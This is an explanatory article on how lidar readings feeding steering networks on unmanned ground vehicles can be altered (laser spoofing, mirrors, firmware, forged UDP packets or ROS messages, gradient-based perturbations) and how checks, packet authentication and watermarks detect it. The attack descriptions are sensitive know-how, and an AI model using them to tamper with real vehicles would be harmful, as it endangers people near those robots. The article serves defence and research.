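# Detecting manipulated lidar input on unmanned ground vehicles before it changes the steering

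## How lidar readings become a steering command

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a wheeled or tracked robot that drives without a person aboard. Many UGVs carry a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and on some of them a neural network turns those distances directly into a steering command. Anyone who can alter the distances may therefore be able to alter the steering. In *Lack of Robustness of LIDAR-Based Deep Learning Systems to Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), Patel, Liu and colleagues reported that even changes smaller than the sensor's accuracy caused the network on their own UGV to produce wrong outputs.

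Researchers call a deliberate change to sensor readings a perturbation. Whether a check can catch one before it changes the steering depends on where it enters between the laser and the wheels, and on how it compares with the errors that a properly working lidar makes.

### Measuring distance with light

A lidar sends out a short pulse of infrared light and waits for the echo. Velodyne LiDAR (2018), the maker of a sensor called the VLP-16, describes the sequence in its manual. The sensor records the time and direction of each shot, the pulse reflects off an obstacle, and a detector paired with the laser records when the echo arrives and how strong it is. Engineers call the method time of flight, and the distance r follows from the round-trip time t and the speed of light c:

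r = c × t / 2

Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, a billionth of a second. Because a lidar pulse travels to an object and back, a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 cm. An echo from a wall 10 m away returns after about 67 nanoseconds.

A 2D lidar sweeps its beam through a single plane, so it doesn't detect anything above or below that plane. The TiM571, a small model from the German sensor maker SICK, weighs 250 g. Vision Systems Design's *SICK introduces 2D ranging laser scanner* lists robotics and mobile vehicles among the uses of its close relative, the TiM551. SICK's datasheet, *TiM571-2050101* (2026), gives the TiM571 a 270-degree sweep in steps of 0.33 degrees, 15 times a second. Each scan is therefore a list of roughly 810 distances, each with a known angle.

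A 3D lidar stacks several beams. The VLP-16 spins 16 lasers, spaced 2 degrees apart vertically, through a full circle. According to its datasheet, Velodyne Lidar's *Puck* (2019), it delivers about 300,000 points a second, which at ten rotations a second makes some 30,000 points per scan. Software turns each distance into a point in space. If ω is the laser's angle above the horizontal and α the rotation angle, then

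x = r cos ω sin α, y = r cos ω cos α, z = r sin ω

and the collection of such points is a point cloud. The formula has a consequence for anyone who tampers with it. Changing r alone slides a point nearer or farther along its beam and can never move it sideways.

### Accuracy and precision

Suppose a TiM571 faces a pale wall exactly 5 m away. Its readings might centre on 5.04 m and vary by a centimetre or so to either side. The 4 cm offset is systematic error, which limits the sensor's accuracy, and the spread around 5.04 m is statistical error, which limits its precision. Averaging a thousand readings will remove nearly all of the spread but leave the offset unchanged.

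SICK's datasheet lists a typical systematic error of ±60 mm and a typical statistical error below 20 mm, or below 10 mm on dark surfaces up to 6 m away. SICK warns that actual errors depend on ambient conditions.

A change to a lidar reading can be within the sensor's stated accuracy and still exceed its normal scatter. In the rest of this discussion, a perturbation is "small" if it is no larger than the stated accuracy. A 50 mm change is small on a TiM571, but if it affects only a few beams on a plain wall, those beams will differ from their neighbours by at least two and a half times the normal scatter. This assumes that neighbouring beams have much the same offset, which is less safe where a dark surface meets a bright one. If the whole scan shifts by 50 mm, comparing neighbouring beams will not reveal the change, because the result looks just like a scan from a sensor with a different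 but ordinary offset.

What counts as "smaller than the sensor accuracy" also depends on the sensor. SICK's *LMS111-10100* (2022), the datasheet for a larger 2D lidar, lists ±30 mm of systematic error and 12 mm of statistical error. Velodyne Lidar gives a single figure for the VLP-16, up to ±3 cm, which a footnote describes as typical performance against a test wall across most of the 16 channels. An attack that stays within the stated accuracy can change a distance reading by twice as much on the TiM571 as on either of the other two.

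### Two designs for steering

Most autonomous vehicles divide the work of driving among modules. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones, describes a common sequence. Perception finds obstacles, localization estimates where the vehicle is, prediction predicts where other things will move, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering and speed. A ground robot typically gets its overall position from satellite navigation or a map, and its short-term motion from wheel encoders and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses acceleration and rotation. It then plans a path to a known goal and adjusts the path to avoid obstacles.

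Each module can stop a false reading. If a self-driving car's lidar reports a ghost vehicle for only one scan, an object tracker that requires objects to persist across scans may discard it, or camera data showing an empty road may override it. Zhang and colleagues stress that a sensor error matters for safety only if it survives every later stage and changes what the vehicle physically does.

In the other design, called end-to-end, a single neural network (here called the steering network) turns sensor data into a steering command without listing obstacles or planning a path. Zhang and colleagues leave end-to-end driving out of their survey because they consider the architecture unusual. That is reasonable for a survey mostly about cars, but its findings about which attacks lose their effect before they reach the steering command may not hold for steering networks.

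Naman Patel and colleagues at New York University built an early example, an indoor UGV that drove along corridors, and presented it at the robotics conference IROS in 2017. *Sensor Modality Fusion with CNNs for UGV Autonomous Driving in Indoor Environments*, as quoted in adioshun's reading notes, describes software that encodes each lidar scan as a 16-bit greyscale image in which brightness represents distance. One convolutional network (a network that detects local patterns in images) processes the lidar image, and another processes the camera image. In one version, a third, small network assigns a weight to each sensor, and the weighted sum of their features determines the steering command. An onboard autopilot converts the command into signals for the motor controllers. The network learned from recordings of a human driving the vehicle by remote control.

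Fang and Choromanska (2020), in *Multi-modal Experts Network for Autonomous Driving*, steer a 1/6-scale truck using a network that takes input from three cameras and a VLP-16 lidar. At each step, the network selects one sensor instead of blending them. If it selects the lidar, a second selector crops the 180-degree forward view to the 60 degrees that look most useful. The network then outputs a steering command between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). They trained it on 43,812 examples of human driving and tested it on 2,384 more from other parts of the same building.

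Two of their results bear on tampering. A network that used only lidar steered more accurately than one that used a single camera. Their mean squared errors were 0.020 and 0.048, or typical errors of about 0.14 and 0.22 on the scale from −1 to 1. The selector also chose the lidar over the cameras whenever the whole lidar was switched on. The researchers designed the selector for sensors that fail and tested it by disabling them, but they did not test a lidar that keeps running and reports wrong distances. Nothing suggests that the cameras on this truck would correct such a lidar, since the network does not use them for steering once it has selected the lidar.

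### Ground robots and cars

Much of the research on lidar attacks concerns cars. Small UGVs usually drive more slowly than cars, which leaves more time to react, but they also tend to carry fewer sensors, so there is less to compare a scan with. Zhang and colleagues note that self-driving cars typically use detailed maps to locate themselves with lane-level precision and rely heavily on combining sensors, whereas robots work in less structured places and rely on what they sense locally.

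Computing power is also more limited. Fang and Choromanska built their selector largely to reduce computation. With the lidar selected, one steering decision took about 36 million arithmetic operations, compared with 205 million for a network that always processed all four sensors. A defence that runs a second large network alongside the first would cancel much of that reduction.

A lidar can also pick up the ground. If a 2D lidar is 30 cm above a flat floor and the robot tips forward by 3 degrees, the forward beam hits the floor less than 6 m ahead. A distant wall then appears to have jumped closer, even though nobody has attacked the sensor. This can happen all the time on rough terrain, so a check that treats sudden jumps as suspicious has to account for it.

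### Where someone can alter a scan

The truck's lidar is a convenient case for following a single scan to the wheels.

The process begins when the lidar sends out light. An attacker can send their own light back into the sensor. This is a form of spoofing, which means sending signals into a sensor so that it reports things that are not there or misses things that are. Zhang and colleagues describe external lasers, steered by moving mirrors, that match the wavelength, pulse width and timing of a commercial lidar. Such a laser can add false points (point injection) or overwrite real echoes so that an object vanishes (point removal). Route Fifty's *Autonomous vehicles can be fooled to ‘see’ nonexistent obstacles* (2020) explains that the attacker has to time this at the level of nanoseconds. Distance and viewing angle also limit the attack, and some newer sensors reject pulses with suspicious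 timing.

The pulse then hits the scene, which an attacker can change. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) describes specially shaped objects that, when placed on a car's roof, hide the car from the networks that detect vehicles in lidar data. That result concerns object detectors for self-driving cars, not steering networks. This kind of attack is difficult to defend against because the lidar is working correctly and measuring the true distances to a real object.

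Next, firmware (the software inside the sensor) converts the echo into a number. Velodyne LiDAR's manual for the VLP-16 describes a web page for changing the sensor's settings and a procedure for updating its firmware. Malicious firmware could report any distance, and every later stage would receive the false number as the original. The manual cautions users against connecting the sensor to a corporate network, but the reason it gives is the volume of data.

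The sensor sends its measurements over an Ethernet cable in UDP packets, without confirming that they arrive. According to Velodyne Lidar, the packets contain distances, reflectivity, rotation angles and time stamps. Reading them takes no special skill because the free network tool Wireshark includes a decoder, as its *packet-vlp16.c File Reference* documents. An attacker on the same network could try to send forged packets or change real ones in transit.

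On many robots, programs on the vehicle's computer pass the scan to one another through software called middleware. The best known is ROS, the Robot Operating System. *SICK LMS111*, a support page from the UGV maker Clearpath Robotics, refers owners of that lidar to ROS. In the original version of ROS, any program with access to the robot's network can publish a message under the name the steering program uses to receive scans, so an attacker can insert a forged scan even if the sensor and cable are sound.

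The truck's software converts the point cloud into a depth map 450 columns wide and 16 rows high, with distance and reflectivity in each cell. Cropping the map to 60 degrees leaves 150 columns, or 2,400 distances. The steering network computes its command from these distances and the matching reflectivity values, and a servo controller moves the wheels.

*A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) covers both cyber-attacks on sensors, which are ways to alter lidar data, and adversarial perturbations, which are choices of what to alter. The attack method limits which alterations are practical. To shift a chosen point by 3 cm with a laser, an attacker would have to time the echo to about 0.2 nanoseconds, while someone who controls the firmware, the link or the middleware can write a different number. The smallest perturbations are therefore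 most plausible as a digital attack.

### When a check raises an alarm

A consistency check tests whether lidar readings agree with physics, with earlier scans or with another sensor. It usually computes a residual, the difference between a measured value and the value predicted from other information, and raises an alarm if the residual exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacked scans the check flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean scans it flags.

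Lowering the threshold raises both. The table shows the trade-off with invented figures for a check on a lidar that delivers 15 scans a second, or 54,000 an hour.

| Threshold on the residual | Detection rate | False alarm rate | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 95% | 10% | 5,400 |
| 40 mm | 80% | 1% | 540 |
| 60 mm | 50% | 0.1% | 54 |

When few scans are altered, even a 1% false alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose an attacker alters 15 scans during an hour's drive. With the 40 mm threshold, the check flags 12 of them and about 540 clean scans. Only one alarm in 46 is then genuine, and a robot that stopped at every alarm would hardly move.

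One way to reduce false alarms is to require three flagged scans in a row before raising an alarm. If false flags were independent from scan to scan, false alarms would then occur about once in 18 hours. They are rarely independent, since a glass door that trips the check on one scan will probably trip it on the next. Waiting also increases the detection delay, the time from the first altered reading to the alarm, because the alarm cannot come before the third altered scan.

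### Three meanings of "before"

The tolerable delay before an alarm depends on which step the alarm must precede. The strictest requirement is that the alarm come before the steering network reads the scan. Checks on the packets or on the scan itself can meet this requirement, but they hold up every scan, clean or not, until the check finishes.

A looser requirement is that the alarm come before the command reaches the actuator, the motor or servo that turns the wheels. The network may already have computed a wrong command, as long as something discards it. *End-to-end learning and sensor fusion with deep convolutional networks* (2018), a master's thesis on an off-road UGV in forest terrain, proposes a model that could do this. While the vehicle drives, the model calculates the path that a steering angle would produce, compares it with a camera image already divided into regions, and accepts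 or rejects the command. The thesis describes the model as a proof of concept with promising results on a small test set. It was designed to judge steering in general, without considering attacks. A vehicle that rejects a command also needs a fallback, such as stopping.

The loosest requirement is an alarm before the vehicle is in danger. The wheels may already have turned, as long as there is still room to stop or steer back. A check that compares the command with the vehicle's resulting movement cannot meet a stricter requirement. How much room there is depends on speed and surroundings. At 1 m/s, the vehicle travels 20 cm during a fifth of a second of wrong steering, which is harmless in an open field but could cause a collision in a narrow corridor.

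## How altered lidar readings change the steering

The closest evidence comes from UGV experiments by Patel and colleagues, in which changes smaller than the lidar's accuracy led to wrong outputs, even though the network was well trained and tolerated ordinary sensor noise. The researchers give steering the vehicle in the wrong direction as an example of what a wrong output can mean.

The researchers called the result somewhat unexpected for a lidar. A camera image varies with light, colour and texture, so it isn't surprising that a network processing one can rely on the wrong detail. A lidar reading is a distance to a surface. A wall that appears 2 cm too close still has the shape of a wall, so one might expect the steering to change only slightly.

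The finding comes from one vehicle with one network. It doesn't give a failure rate, and a wrong output on a single scan may not necessarily take the vehicle off its path. Later work from the same laboratory doesn't fill this gap. Patel, Saridena and colleagues cited the result in *Adversarial Learning-Based On-Line Anomaly Monitoring for Assured Autonomy* (2018), where they built a monitor for a UGV's steering, but they tested it by having a person steer the vehicle into a wall, without altering the lidar data.

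Research on cameras offers some evidence that this weakness is not limited to one laboratory's robot, though camera images and lidar scans are different inputs. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) adapts an existing attack on image classifiers to networks that predict steering from camera images recorded on roads. It reports that minor changes to the image were enough to mislead the networks.

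### Why tolerance of noise is not enough

A very simple steering network shows how a network can tolerate noise and still fail. Suppose it computes its steering angle as a weighted sum of the readings from 1,000 lidar beams, and each weight has a magnitude of 0.01 radians per metre. Changing one reading by 1 m then changes the steering angle by 0.01 radians, or roughly half a degree. Some weights are positive, so a larger reading turns the vehicle left, while others are negative, so a larger reading turns it right.

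An attacker who knows the sign of each weight can change every reading by 2 cm, lengthening those with positive weights and shortening those with negative weights. Each beam then adds 0.0002 rad in the same direction, and together they change the steering output by 0.2 rad, or more than 11 degrees. On a robot with 50 cm between its axles, front wheels held 0.2 rad off course would carry it about 20 cm sideways in the first metre.

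Random noise of 2 cm also moves each beam's contribution by about 0.0002 rad, but in directions unrelated to the weights, so most of the changes cancel. The typical total grows only with the square root of the number of beams. For 1,000 beams, it is 0.0002 × √1,000, or about 0.006 rad. This is a third of a degree, too small for anyone watching the robot to notice.

In general, if the network computes

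f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and the attacker can change each reading by at most ε, the largest possible change in the output is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

whereas independent noise with standard deviation σ changes it by a typical amount of

σ × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

With n weights of equal magnitude and ε equal to σ, the attack has √n times the effect of the noise. √n is about 28 for the 810 beams of a TiM571 and about 49 for the 2,400 distances that the network on Fang and Choromanska's truck reads after cropping. More beams give the robot a better view of its surroundings but also increase the attacker's advantage over the noise.

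Training with added noise reduces the squared weights, but how far an attacker can change the steering depends on the sum of the absolute weights. In a linear network trained to minimise squared error, the noise adds σ² × (w₁² + … + wₙ²) to the average error. In the example, that term is only 0.00004, so reducing it further would barely lower the error, and the sum of the absolute weights can stay large.

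Training a network on disturbed input helps it handle similar disturbances. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) retrained a camera-based steering network for a Volkswagen Passat on artificially degraded images. The retrained network completed all 12 of its runs with mud on the windscreen, raindrops, glare or a wet road, while the original network completed one of 12. However, these disturbances were not tailored to the network's weights, as an attacker's could be.

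One objection to the linear example is that many of a robot's readings change by around 2 cm whenever it moves 2 cm to one side in a corridor. A network that steered by 0.2 rad in response would swerve constantly and fail early driving tests.

Neighbouring lidar beams usually hit the same surface, so real movement changes their readings together. If the network's weights on neighbouring beams have opposite signs, the effects of these changes largely cancel and the robot drives normally. An attacker who moves neighbouring readings in opposite directions makes the effects add up, which changes the steering. Ordinary driving data seldom contains such scans, so training does not force the network to respond sensibly to them. The altered readings form a jagged surface, which a check on the scan can look for.

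Shifting every reading in the scan by the same amount has no effect on the steering if the network's positive and negative weights balance. If the network mostly follows one wall, the weights don't balance, and the robot will follow that wall at the wrong distance.

### Where real networks depart from the formula

Near any given scan, a real steering network behaves approximately like a weighted sum, where each reading's weight is the slope of the output with respect to that reading. These slopes change as the scan changes, so attackers usually work in small steps. They calculate the slopes, move the readings slightly in the harmful direction, pull back any reading that has moved beyond the permitted limit, and repeat. Researchers call this projected gradient descent. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026), in *LiDAR-SHIELD*, a toolkit for attacking lidar networks under test, used 40 steps,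 each a thirtieth of the permitted shift.

The formula can overstate the effect because the truck's steering command cannot go beyond −1 or 1, and many units inside a network stop responding once their input is low enough. The slopes also differ between beams. If a handful of beams dominate, the attacker's advantage over noise is smaller than √n, although the attacker then needs to alter fewer readings.

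An estimate based on the slopes can also understate the effect when a network makes a hard choice. The truck's selector picks one sensor and then one 60-degree window. A perturbation just large enough to change this choice can replace the entire input to the rest of the network, and the steering may jump by more than the estimate.

Rounding can also remove small changes. Patel's 2017 indoor UGV stored distances as 16-bit brightness values. Over a range of 30 m, 16 bits give steps of about half a millimetre, so a 2 cm change survives. With 8 bits, the steps would be almost 12 cm and most 2 cm changes would disappear, but the few readings close to a rounding boundary would jump by a full step.

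The attacks described so far require white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network well enough to calculate its slopes. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the network's outputs. Gkillas and colleagues also ran a black-box attack in which an algorithm placed 20 extra points near each target object, using up to 1,000 trial queries per target. It cut the accuracy of a lidar object detector by about a quarter. An attacker can't run 1,000 trials on a passing robot between two scans, and would therefore need a copy of the network or a similar network on which to develop an attack that also works on the robot.

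### What lasers do to a real scan

The calculation so far has given the attacker control over every beam to the centimetre. Attacks with light have offered much less than that.

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an attack on self-driving cars that injects false lidar points. It was intended to make the lidar software in Baidu's Apollo driving system detect an obstacle close in front of the car. The researchers first reproduced an earlier spoofing technique. According to their project page, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based AV Perception*, the false points covered only 8 degrees horizontally, too little to form a convincing road obstacle near the car. Communications of the ACM likewise reported that the device could not fake anything as dense and complex as a real object.

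The researchers searched for arrangements of points that Apollo's network would wrongly detect as an obstacle even though they did not resemble one. Optimization alone worked poorly, but combining it with a broader sampling of possible positions raised the success rate to around 75%. They then built two driving scenarios to examine the consequences for safety and traffic flow. In Government Technology, the team gave the example of a fake stationary truck, projected at a junction or from a vehicle ahead of the victim.

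The attack fooled one obstacle detector 75% of the time. That rate doesn't apply to a steering network, which doesn't have to classify a cluster of points as a vehicle. The cluster might have no effect on the steering, or the network might steer away from points that no detector would recognise as an object.

In the linear example, if the 1,000 beams cover 270 degrees, an 8-degree window contains about 30 of them. To turn the output by 0.2 rad, an attacker would have to move those 30 readings by an average of 67 cm, assuming that the weights in the window share a sign. An injected obstacle could easily move them that far, because a false object 3 m in front of a wall changes each reading by 3 m. On the truck, 8 degrees would cover 20 of the 150 columns in the cropped depth map.

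Spoofing has become more capable since 2019, so the narrow window of that year is a poor guide to what a laser can reach now. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025), in *Hi-ALPS*, report that Sato and colleagues, who compared spoofing across different lidars and detectors, spoofed 6,000 points. That would be a fifth of the points in a VLP-16 scan.

An attacker who can reach many beams may still be unable to set each one precisely, even with accurate timing. Lidar pulses commonly last several nanoseconds, so a false echo meant to move a reading by 2 cm would overlap the real one almost completely, and the reported distance would depend on how the sensor handles the combined signal. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari use the 6,000-point figure to justify the size of their perturbations, but they concede that placing real laser echoes at the positions chosen in a simulation would probably be difficult.

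### Mirrors and objects

An attack with a mirror needs no timing, because the mirror redirects the lidar's own pulses. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used flat mirrors to add and remove objects in the scans of an Ouster OS1-128, a 128-channel lidar on the roof of a test car.

To remove an object, the mirror sends the beams elsewhere. If they never return, the sensor records empty space. If they reach the ground or another surface, the sensor reports a plausible reading in the wrong place. In one test the object was a traffic cone. To add an object, the mirror sends the beam to a second surface and back along the same route. The sensor assumes that the light travelled in a straight line, so it reports

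measured distance = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the second surface

and places the point behind the mirror. With a mirror 3 m away and a wall 4 m from the mirror, the lidar reports a surface at 7 m.

The mirrors used to remove objects from the lidar readings measured about 60 by 40 cm, and the researchers joined 30 cm tiles into larger surfaces to add objects. A mirror 60 cm wide, seen face-on from 5 m, spans about 7 degrees, or some 20 beams of a TiM571, and the readings within that span change by metres. Yahia and colleagues also tested a car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, and the false points led to unnecessary emergency braking. Autoware is modular, so the false points affected the braking through an object detector and a planner. The geometry suggests a different danger for a steering network in a corridor, where a mirror on the wall could look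 like an open side passage.

Other objects work through their shape or material. The rooftop shapes hide a car from lidar detectors, and the aluminium mats that Yahia and colleagues describe from earlier work remove lidar points. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) attacked segmentation networks, which label each lidar point as road, vehicle or something else, by making small changes to the driving environment. In each case the attacker has to choose a shape or position before the vehicle arrives, and the effect changes as the vehicle moves.

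The phrase "adversarial attack" tends to hide the difference between convincing false data and input that exploits a flaw in the steering network. A network that turns away from a convincing phantom obstacle is working as intended, but on false data. Better training against perturbations would not stop it from turning, and might even make it respond to the phantom more reliably. The jagged 2 cm pattern exploits a flaw in the network itself, since no sensible driver would turn 11 degrees because of it.

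### Coarse changes and precise changes

These attacks suggest that light and objects usually cause coarse changes in part of a scan, often by tens of centimetres or metres, and that precise changes of a few centimetres across many beams generally require access to the sensor's firmware, its data link or the software that handles the scan.

For the 2026 tests on the Passat, Lambertenghi and colleagues wrote a program that received each raw scan on the moving car, altered it and passed it on to the driving software, which needed no modification. Adding random noise to a scan took between 1 and 7 milliseconds on average, and passing the data through the extra program added at most 2.5 milliseconds. This was a test rig with a powerful computer on board, used with the owners' permission. An intruder with the same position in the network could alter scans in the same way.

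As an exception to this rule, an attacker can shorten readings without access to the robot by fixing a board to a wall. A board 2 cm thick shortens every reading that lands on it by 2 cm or slightly more. The attacker could add a pattern of ridges, but can't easily keep a chosen ridge under a chosen beam, because the beams sweep across the board as the robot drives. The attacker could therefore realistically produce a smooth change over one stretch of wall, but not choose the harmful sign of the change for each of 1,000 beams on every scan.

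Another exception comes from software that corrects a scan for the vehicle's movement. The vehicle moves during the fraction of a second a rotating lidar needs for each turn, so the software uses the estimated motion to correct the points' positions. An attacker who falsifies that estimate, for instance by spoofing satellite navigation, can shift points across the whole scan without tampering with the lidar. However, the shifts depend on the false motion, so the attacker can't choose them beam by beam.

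A precise and widespread change to the lidar readings suggests that the attacker got in through the data path, but a coarse change is weak evidence of the entry point, because someone who controls the data can insert a phantom wall as easily as a 2 cm ripple.

### Evidence from object detectors

Most recent studies of small perturbations measure their effect on networks that detect objects in lidar data for cars. In *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues (2025) attacked a detector called SECOND, using a simulated 64-channel lidar in the CARLA driving simulator. Gkillas and colleagues attacked SECOND and a second detector, PointPillars, on simulated scans and on KITTI, a collection of real scans recorded from a car in traffic.

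In both studies, the attacker had white-box access and could move each point by up to a fixed distance. The researchers measured mean average precision, a standard score for how well a detector finds, classifies and locates objects. The table gives the share of the clean score that remained under attack.

| Largest shift per point | SECOND, simulated scans | SECOND, real scans | PointPillars, simulated scans | PointPillars, real scans |
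|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 99% | – | – | – |
| 3 cm | 93% | – | – | – |
| 5 cm | 89% | 91% | 23% | 33% |
| 7 cm | 83% | 83% | 14% | 20% |
| 10 cm | 73% | 65% | 3% | 11% |

The choice of network matters far more than the size of the shift. With a 5 cm shift, SECOND kept about nine-tenths of its score, while PointPillars lost two-thirds or more. SECOND divides space into small boxes and PointPillars into vertical columns, and Gkillas and colleagues suggest that the columns are more sensitive to exact coordinates. Neither detector's results are a sound basis for predicting how a steering network would respond.

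Only the first two rows fall within the ±3 cm accuracy that Velodyne states for the VLP-16, and in those rows SECOND lost at most 7%. This loss is hard to compare with the UGV result, which looks much more severe, because the loss is an average over many objects, while the UGV result is a finding that wrong outputs can occur. The two studies report nearly identical figures for SECOND on simulated scans. These figures shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because the studies share several researchers and use the same kind of simulated recording.

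These attacks could also move points sideways, so an attacker who can alter only the measured distances could not reproduce some of the results in the table. Those results require access to the point cloud after the software has computed the coordinates.

Removing or adding points harmed some networks more than slightly shifting every point. On the real scans, SECOND kept 74% of its score after the most influential 1% of points were removed and 65% after 300 false points were added, each movable by up to 50 cm from its starting place. Both attacks harmed it more than shifting every point by 5 cm. PointPillars showed the opposite pattern, keeping 62% of its score after removal and 76% after injection, but 33% after the 5 cm shift. A defence designed only for tiny shifts would miss the more harmful of these attacks on SECOND.

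Gkillas and colleagues also attacked segmentation networks that read the scan as an image of distances, much like the depth map on the truck. One of them, LENet, scored 64.7 on clean data, 38.3 under a white-box attack, and 19.5 under a black-box attack with the same limit on changes to each value. Since an attacker with more knowledge can always do at least as well, the white-box attack must have fallen well short of the worst case. Robustness scores often depend as much on the attack used as on the network.

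Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari used no knowledge of the network. They tested six detectors on KITTI by altering a quarter or half of the points on each detected object. At the mildest level, points moved in random directions by no more than 1% of the diagonal of the box around the object, or about 5 cm for a car. This had no significant effect on any of the detectors. At the next level, randomly chosen points moved towards the object's centre, and with half the points altered the detectors kept about 75% of their score. At the highest level, which added or removed points on the outside of the object, they kept less than half.

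The experiment only partly supports the explanation from the linear example, that random shifts cancel and directed shifts add up. When the researchers moved points towards the centre, they dropped the 1% limit and let a point travel as far as the centre itself. The directed shifts could therefore be much larger than the random ones, so the results do not separate the effect of direction from the effect of distance.

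### From a wrong output to a wrong path

A detector's score on recorded scans may also be a poor predictor of how a vehicle behaves. Lambertenghi and colleagues compared the two on the Passat, which they drove at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars. They tested 31 lidar perturbations on recorded data, including simulated snow, missing beams and several kinds of noise, and drove with those that their software could produce quickly enough. None of the perturbations was designed to attack the network.

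With impulse noise, which displaces scattered points, the detector still found on average 96% of the objects it had found in clean scans. But the car failed at all three noise strengths tested, colliding twice and turning too little once. When the researchers removed points at random, the detector found only 74% of the objects, yet the car completed the route. Across the perturbations, the loss of detections correlated only moderately with driving failures (rank correlation 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match).

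The researchers' explanation is timing. During the real runs, parked cars briefly disappeared from the detector's output and then reappeared, and the planner could not settle on a stable path. An average over a recording hides these brief disappearances. A few well-timed scans could therefore matter more to an attacker than a high overall success rate.

The car's lidar software was modular, so these results describe a detector and a planner. The Passat instead steered from a camera through an end-to-end network. Under 41 of 42 camera perturbations, its steering command deviated at some moment by more than a sixth of a turn of the steering wheel, even where the average error was tiny. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two systems' responses to both the sensors and the end-to-end design, which has no separate stages to absorb an error. Their tests can't separate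 the two effects, because no vehicle in the study steered from lidar through a single network the way Patel and colleagues' UGV did.

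## Verifying the sensor and its data link

An attacker who wants to make precise changes across a whole scan will most likely tamper with the firmware, the cable or the middleware. The robot's computer can check for such tampering by testing whether a scan came unaltered from its own lidar. Because this test doesn't depend on whether the distances look right, it flags a one-millimetre change as readily as a phantom wall.

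### Authenticating each packet

The standard tool is a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that the sender computes from the data and a secret key. The lidar and the robot's computer both hold the key K. For each packet, the lidar computes

tag = MAC(K, counter, data)

where the counter goes up by one with every packet. It sends the counter and the tag along with the data. The computer repeats the calculation on what it received and discards the packet if the tags differ. Changing one distance by a millimetre produces an unrelated tag, and someone without the key can only guess the right one. With a 16-byte tag, a guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. The checksums that network hardware uses to catch transmission errors don't help here, because they need no key and an attacker can recompute them.

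The counter prevents replay. An attacker could record packets while a corridor is empty and send them again, tags included, when someone is standing in it. The computer rejects the old packets because their counters are no higher than the last one it accepted. It must tolerate gaps in the count, because UDP packets sometimes get lost and treating every gap as an attack would cause false alarms on a busy network.

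A counter alone does not reveal delay. If an attacker delays every packet by half a second, the tags remain valid and the counters still arrive in order, but a robot moving at 1 m/s steers by a scan taken 50 cm back. To detect the delay, the computer must compare an authenticated time stamp in each packet with its own clock. It also needs a time limit to detect when packets stop arriving.

Authenticating each packet takes little time or bandwidth. For example, a lidar that produces 300,000 points a second and puts 400 points in each 1,200-byte packet sends 750 packets a second. Adding a 16-byte tag and an 8-byte counter makes each packet 2% longer. A processor that computes tags at 100 megabytes a second, a modest rate for a robot's main computer, needs 12 microseconds per packet, or less than 1% of its time in total. The small processor inside a lidar may be slower. Each packet covers about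 5 degrees of the scan, and the computer can reject one that fails the check before its data reaches the steering network.

The secret keys used to authenticate lidar packets are harder to manage. If every sensor of one model holds the same key, someone who extracts it from a single unit can forge packets for all of them. Giving each sensor its own key limits this risk, but a technician who replaces a broken lidar in the field then has to pair the new one with the robot. An intruder on the robot's computer may also find the key there and use it to forge scans. Digital signatures prevent this because the computer holds only a public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. Signatures take much longer to compute, so systems commonly use them once, at start-up, to agree on a fresh shared key.

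### What lidars and ROS 2 provide

The packet fields that Velodyne lists for the VLP-16 do not include an authentication tag. A robot builder can add one with a small computer next to the lidar. This protects the data on the rest of the network, but not on the short cable between the lidar and that computer. Other makers may do more, so the builder has to check each model.

ROS 2 improves on the original ROS's middleware by passing messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a standard with a security extension. The extension can verify each participant's identity, restrict what it may do, and sign and encrypt messages (Fazzari, 2019, *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*). An operator can therefore allow only the lidar's driver, the program that reads the sensor's packets, to publish scans.

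ROS 2 leaves its security features off until someone creates the keys and enables them. One reason to leave them off is speed. In *Expose secure communication only with specified entities*, a post to other ROS developers, Tomoya prefers to leave traffic inside the robot unauthenticated and unencrypted for performance, and to secure only the programs that communicate with the outside. That would leave the steering program open to forged scans from any other program on the same computer. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018), co-written by researchers from the US Army's ground vehicle robotics group, measured the latency and throughput of ROS 2 on wired and wireless networks. It warns that a poor security setup can slow the system considerably and still fail to protect it. However, lidar scans seldom need to be secret, and DDS lets an operator sign messages without encrypting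 them.

ROS 2 security protects lidar data only from the driver onward. If an attacker forges a packet on the cable from the lidar, the driver converts it into a scan and signs it, and the steering program receives a false scan with a valid signature.

### Watermarks in the point cloud

Some researchers hide the proof of origin in the points themselves. *LiDAR Data Integrity Verification for Autonomous Vehicle* (Changalvala and Malik, 2019) proposed a watermark for self-driving cars, and *Sensor Data Integrity Verification for Real-time and Resource Constrained Systems* (Changalvala, 2021) describes it in detail. The sensor divides space into small cubes and replaces the points in each cube with a single point at one of eight positions, which encodes three hidden bits. The receiver reads the bits and compares them with the expected pattern. A mismatch shows where someone has added or removed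 an object.

The cubes have to be small, or the watermark itself harms perception. Changalvala ran a car detector called VoxelNet on 25 KITTI road scans. With cubes 8 cm wide, its score for locating cars in three dimensions was 75, close to the 77 on the original scans. The score fell to 65 with 10 cm cubes and to 35 with 30 cm cubes.

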